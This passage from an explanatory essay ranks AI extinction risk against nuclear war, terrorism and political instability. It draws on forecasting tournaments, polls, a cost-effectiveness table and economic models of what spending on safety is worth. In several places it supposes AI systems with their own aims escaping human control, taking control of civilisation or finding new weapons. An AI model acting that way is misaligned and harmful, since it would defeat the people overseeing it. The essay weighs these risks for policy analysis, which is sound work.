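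*Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity’s survival by 2100* (2026) describes the AI threat in the Commission's top tier as malicious use, mainly to make biological weapons. But the tournament asked about extinction from AI in general, whether or not anybody intended it. If part of the forecasters' 3 percent estimate reflects the risk from AI systems with aims of their own, stopping bioterrorists would remove only some of the risk.

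The Commission therefore supports only half of the case that signatories of the 2023 statement make for ranking AI with nuclear war. It puts AI in the same tier, but because of a danger for which people are always to blame. A sceptic could accept the Commission's whole list and still think that AI will never escape human control.

### Governments and the public

The US Congress also requested a comparison, in the same 2022 law that defined existential risk. The resulting study, RAND (2024), assessed AI and nuclear war together with asteroid and comet impacts, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It covered threats of global collapse and human extinction, so the government was already grouping AI with such threats two years before the Lancet Commission reported, though inclusion in the group doesn't establish AI's rank within it.

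National risk registers are of limited use for this question. Britain's *National Risk Register* (2023) gives a pandemic a 5 to 25 percent chance of happening within five years and puts it in the highest class of impact, which starts at about 1,000 deaths. These classes suit officials planning for hospital beds and power cuts, but a disaster that killed everyone in Britain would fall in the same class as one that killed 2,000 people. The register lists AI among slow-moving "chronic" risks, which it describes but does not score.

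In a Quinnipiac survey of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to an Our World in Data article of November 2026. This doesn't measure how likely they thought the threat was, because someone who put the chance at either 1 percent or 50 percent could reasonably be very concerned.

When pollsters ask the public for probabilities, the answers can be nearly meaningless. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, the typical answer for human extinction was 5 percent when people had to give a percentage. When they had to give odds, such as 1 in 1,000, and saw examples of very unlikely events, it was about 1 in 15 million. One of the institute's researchers wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible. They probably are,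 but nobody has tested by how much. Even if superforecasters were a hundred times less susceptible than the public, their answers could still depend heavily on the form of the question.

### No past frequency to start from

Forecasters usually start with how often something has happened before. Insurers can price fire insurance because thousands of houses burn every year. But humanity has never gone extinct, and no nuclear war has killed a tenth of the world's population, so both counts are zero.

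Zero still contains some information. Some participants in the tournament used a statistical shortcut called the *rule of three*. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95 percent confident that its chance per trial is below 3/*n*. In 2022 the world had gone 77 years since Hiroshima and Nagasaki without a nuclear catastrophe, which gives an upper limit of

3/77 ≈ 3.9% per year

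A risk of 3.9 percent a year would add up to about a 95 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100, so the record is consistent with anything from almost no risk to near certainty. The rule also assumes the risk is the same every year, which is doubtful for a period that includes both the Cuban Missile Crisis and the calm of the 1990s.

Forecasters then have to adjust the number by judgement. Some counted near misses and guessed how likely each one was to end in war. Others asked how Russia would react to defeat in Ukraine. One team said its answers differed by a factor of ten or more depending on the starting point. Published estimates of the risk that nuclear war poses to human survival over about a century run from 0.005 to 1.58 percent, a 300-fold range, although some cover outcomes other than extinction. AI has no comparable history, so forecasters have to rely even more on argument.

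### Who takes part

The tournament's experts were not a random sample. AI engineers who think talk of extinction is silly are unlikely to spend months discussing it. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they often worry about AI. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

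The background material on AI may also have influenced the forecasters. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent, and a forecaster with no firm opinion could easily have stayed close to that figure.

Medians can also hide how much forecasters disagree. If six forecasters say 0.1 percent and five say 20 percent, the median is 0.1 percent, but the average is about 9 percent. If one of the six switched to 20 percent, the median would rise to 20 percent. Some of the tournament's participants were also more certain than any evidence could justify. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* (Grilo 2024) found that 7 out of 163 put the risk of extinction from AI at exactly zero, and 10 out of 161 did so for nuclear war.

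People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear weapons and disease, so part of each person's answer seems to reflect a general sense of how fragile the world is. A gloomy temperament would raise all the figures together, which is a reason to trust people's ranking of the threats more than the size of their numbers. For extinction by 2100, the superforecasters ranked AI above nuclear war, even though few of them had any connection with effective altruism and most thought the risk very small. That is better evidence for the ranking than Ord's much larger gap between the two risks, but it doesn't show that either risk is large.

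### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 of 172. AI improved much faster than participants expected. In July 2025, for example, it reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3 percent chance of doing so by then, and experts 8.6 percent. Across four such measures of progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

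More recent forecasts have also been wrong. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

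Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, for instance. Participants who did well on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about human survival than those who did badly. The superforecasters' errors therefore don't show that they are also wrong about extinction, or that the worried experts are right. A simple rule that continued the existing trend did better than the typical individual forecaster, but such a rule can't help predict an event that has never happened.

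A mathematics score measures what AI can do, but the risk also depends on what aims AI systems have, who uses them and whether people can stop them. Faster progress would leave less time to solve problems with AI's aims, use and control, but it could also help to solve them. We can't tell which effect is stronger from the fact that forecasters were wrong about the speed of progress.

After the tournament, superforecasters estimated how likely AI would be to cause extinction if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, their median rose more than fourfold, to about 1 percent. Many had thought such an early arrival unlikely, and they gave only a 1 percent chance that Nick Bostrom would say it existed by 2030. The faster progress since then is a good reason to think their original estimate of 0.38 percent was too low by their own reasoning. But even their higher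 estimate is only a third of the experts' 3 percent, so the two groups still disagree widely about what such machines would do.

In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. Over the next thousand years, and for a wider range of terrible outcomes that included a collapse in population or well-being, the worried group said 40 percent and the sceptics 30 percent. The sceptics apparently saw dangers in advanced AI, but they thought it was a long way off and that people would have time to prepare.

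## From estimates to priorities

A larger risk doesn't always deserve the next dollar, or the next year of someone's career. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and very few institutes study how to slow it, but many scientists think it is extremely hard to slow. The example comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide by a non-profit that gives careers advice. The guide breaks the good done by extra spending into three parts, which for a catastrophe are roughly these:

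- *Expected loss* is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the harm it would do.
- *Tractability* is the share of the risk that people would remove by doubling the effort they put into it.
- *Neglectedness* is how little they already spend. People usually take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar tends to achieve less.

Combining them gives

risk removed per extra dollar ≈ *R* × *t* / *S*

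where *R* is the risk, *t* is the share of it that doubling the spending would remove, and *S* is current spending. Neglect is only a good sign if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons.

### A worked ranking

The table below ranks AI, nuclear war, terrorism and instability in three ways. For AI and nuclear war it uses the superforecasters' figures from the 2022 tournament. The other assumptions are rough or simply invented:

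- A disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity kills one billion people on average, unless it causes extinction and kills eight billion.
- Terrorists account for a quarter of the superforecasters' biological risk, and ordinary attacks go on killing people at the 2025 rate for 75 years.
- Instability kills two million people a year, the average toll of wars and political famines in the twentieth century according to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*. Its direct chance of causing extinction is 1 in 100,000.
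- Doubling the yearly spending on any threat removes 5 percent of its extinction risk.

| Threat | Expected deaths by 2100 | Chance of extinction by 2100 | Assumed yearly spending | Extinction risk removed by an extra $1 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 48 million | 0.38% | $2 billion | 1 in 10,500 |
| Nuclear war | 45 million | 0.074% | $4 billion | 1 in 108,000 |
| Terrorism | 2.6 million | 0.0025% | $100 billion | 1 in 80 million |
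| Instability | 150 million | 0.001% | $50 billion | 1 in 100 million |

Political instability ranks first by expected deaths only at the twentieth century's death rate, which includes two world wars. At the 2025 rate, its expected toll would be about 18 million, and it would rank third. AI and nuclear war are almost level, so their order depends on the average death toll assumed for a disaster short of extinction. If that toll were two billion, nuclear war would have 84 million expected deaths and AI 65 million. Using the tournament's expert forecasts instead of the superforecasters' would raise AI's figure to 330 million, the highest of the four threats.

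AI's lead over nuclear war on extinction risk is harder to overturn, because the experts also rated AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. To reverse the order, someone would have to think the forecasters badly underestimated nuclear winter or badly overestimated AI. The order of terrorism and instability means very little because it is based on invented figures.

AI's lead over nuclear war grows to about ten times when the two are compared by risk reduced per dollar. Tractability is the assumption most likely to change that result. If nobody knows how to give an advanced AI system the right aims, doubling the spending might remove only 0.5 percent of the risk, which would put AI about level with nuclear war.

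AI is also becoming less neglected. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for grant seekers and grantmakers, lists donors who gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, with some money counted twice. If the other terms in the formula stay the same, tripling the budget cuts the value of the next dollar to a third.

This calculation can easily go wrong if it counts only some of the spending. Foundations give little to nuclear work. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page says that a consortium of funders received more than $68 million in promising proposals in its first round and could award only $5.4 million. If nuclear spending in the table were $50 million instead of $4 billion, nuclear war's score would jump to nearly eight times AI's. But doubling $50 million wouldn't remove as much risk as doubling $4 billion, so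 *t* would have to fall as well.

### How much future people count

Counting future people fully would make the extinction column matter far more than the deaths column. To defend this, 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine leaving broken glass in a forest. A child who cuts a foot on it in a hundred years is hurt just as badly as one who cuts a foot tomorrow. Future people can't vote or buy anything today, so governments and markets neglect them. But the glass example doesn't quite apply to extinction, which would prevent future people from existing rather than hurt them.

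Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, add that the argument implies policies that voters in a democracy would reject. If losing future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should impose huge sacrifices on its citizens for tiny reductions in risk. For example, it might cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies.

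The philosopher David Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count fully. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad still denies that reducing extinction risk must be overwhelmingly valuable. The simplest model in the paper gives every century the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*V* = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

If existential risk is 20 percent per century, the future is worth only four times as much as this century, compared with almost a thousand times as much if the risk is 0.1 percent. Bostrom's estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future lives assumes ten million more centuries, but humanity would almost certainly not survive that long at either level of risk. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that ignoring this background risk is one of the mistakes that inflate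 such estimates.

Suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, the value of this century plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives *fv*. The risk *r* cancels out because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter expected future to save. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1.

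Thorstad sees one good way to escape this result, which is to suppose that the danger is high now but will soon fall. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.01 percent afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries. The same cut is worth three centuries if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts 50. Similarly, someone with a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of this weekend should do almost anything to survive it, but someone who faced those odds every day for a year would almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

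Thorstad finds little reason to expect growing wisdom or wealth to end the danger soon. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, considers whether settling other planets could end it. Self-sufficient colonies might survive a nuclear war on Earth, but an AI system could reach them.

A bigger gap is that Thorstad sets aside the idea that AI itself could end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Many people who rank AI first think that how it turns out will determine how safe later centuries are, so they would most want Thorstad to answer this argument. Such an authority might also be the permanent tyranny that Caplan feared.

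### What people alive today would pay

Large spending to reduce AI's existential risk may be justified even without counting future people. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) left them out. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, so avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of national income per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent.

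Jones then built a model in which people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The baseline is a 1 percent chance of extinction from AI over ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of national income every year for a decade. Counting one future generation, the same size as the present one, raises this to 29.5 percent.

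Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of national income, and in about two-thirds of the runs it was at least 1 percent. One percent is more than $310 billion a year for the United States, according to an interview with Jones by Gilson (2026). In a third of the runs, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

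Jones's result depends heavily on the size of the risk. With a risk of 0.1 percent over the decade and the other baseline figures unchanged, the best amount to spend is nothing. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, comes to about 0.05 percent per decade. Someone who trusted both that figure and Jones's model would therefore spend nothing. However, the forecast dates from 2022, before much of AI's recent progress.

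Priorities also depend on what prevention costs. In Jones's baseline, spending 1 percent of American income for ten years, about $3.1 trillion, would cut the risk by only about 0.03 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley think less than $400 billion over a decade could cut the combined risk from AI, nuclear war and pandemics by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would make each point of risk reduction more than 20 times cheaper. They value that 0.1-point reduction at $517 billion or more to Americans alive today. Both sets of costs are guesses. If prevention is anywhere near as cheap as Shulman and Thornley suppose, some spending is worthwhile even at risks too low to justify it in Jones's model.

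### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that the 2023 statement directed attention to the wrong problem. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most signatories probably thought runaway AI was still some way off. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. Lazar and colleagues said AI was already doing harm, and was sure to worsen inequality and help powerful governments and companies restrict people's freedom. They asked why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it wouldn't do the hard work of controlling the AI it already had.

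The argument about urgency has held up worst, since AI has improved much faster than most forecasters expected. Even in 2023, a distant danger could have been urgent if preparing for it would take a long time. The point about motives is still a good one. The company leaders who signed were well placed to gain power from AI and were proposing rules that could protect their position.

Researchers can test whether extinction warnings make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.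 Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were or how much they would matter, depending on the experiment.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests the headlines may have distracted them from those harms. But the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

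This is good evidence that reading such warnings doesn't stop people worrying about present harms. It is weaker evidence about governments, because a voter can worry about two things at once more easily than a small regulator can work on both. Extinction warnings may also have less effect than either side assumes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health.

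### The costs of getting the ranking wrong

Ranking AI too high as a threat could concentrate control of it. Rules strict enough to stop every dangerous project might leave the strongest systems with one government or two or three companies. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no company today earns even 1 percent of the world's income. A company with a legal monopoly on advanced AI might earn that much. Emergency powers to monitor everyone who owns enough computing power could also remain in force after the emergency ends.

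Delay would also lead to deaths if AI speeds up medicine. Quillette's *Creators and Destroyers of Worlds* claims that giving up on superintelligence could quickly result in more than a billion deaths, but doesn't show how it gets that number. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent even 5 percent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean three million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would be worth it only if it cut the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points, a tenth of the superforecasters' estimate for AI. Jones found in earlier work that people might sensibly accept quite large risks from AI if it also reduced mortality.

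Ranking AI too low would leave people unprepared. They can't train inspectors, agree on how to verify a treaty or learn to check an AI system's aims within a week of discovering that they need to. Countries that ran short of protective equipment in the COVID-19 pandemic could buy more later, but if people lost control of AI, they might never be able to correct the mistake.

If a country spent 1 percent of its income guarding against a danger that never came, it would be slightly poorer and could stop spending. That is a strong reason to pay for safety research, independent tests and emergency plans even if the danger is uncertain. It doesn't justify every precaution, because a permanent surveillance state might be as hard to undo as the disaster it was meant to prevent. Emergency powers should therefore expire unless legislators renew them.

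### Whether one list makes sense

A single ranked list treats the threats as separate, which they often aren't. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, notes that in many stories of extinction by AI, an engineered virus or a nuclear war does the killing. Benthall finds it odd that these stories make people worry more about AI than about epidemiology or disarmament. The complaint is fair, but it applies less to an AI system that takes control without killing anyone, or one that finds a weapon nobody has thought of.

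The overlap between AI and nuclear war can change which ranks higher. Suppose a quarter of the superforecasters' 4 percent risk of a nuclear catastrophe comes from wars that would not happen without AI. Counting those wars under AI raises its figure from 2.13 to 3.13 percent and lowers nuclear war's to 3 percent, so AI moves into first place even though the world is no more dangerous. 80,000 Hours warns that the way people divide up a subject can also affect how pressing a problem looks. For example, malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it.

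Listing the threats separately understates the risk from political instability more than any other. Instability has the smallest chance of causing extinction in the table, but if stable governments would cut the extinction risks from AI and nuclear war by a tenth, it is responsible for another 0.045 percentage points. That is about 45 times its direct risk and more than half of the figure for nuclear war.

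A list of threats can still help a government notice that it has nobody working on one of them. But when it is deciding what to fund, it makes more sense to rank the possible measures, counting all the risk each one removes. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would hinder terrorists whether or not they had an AI adviser, and would also hinder an AI system that needed someone to make a virus for it.
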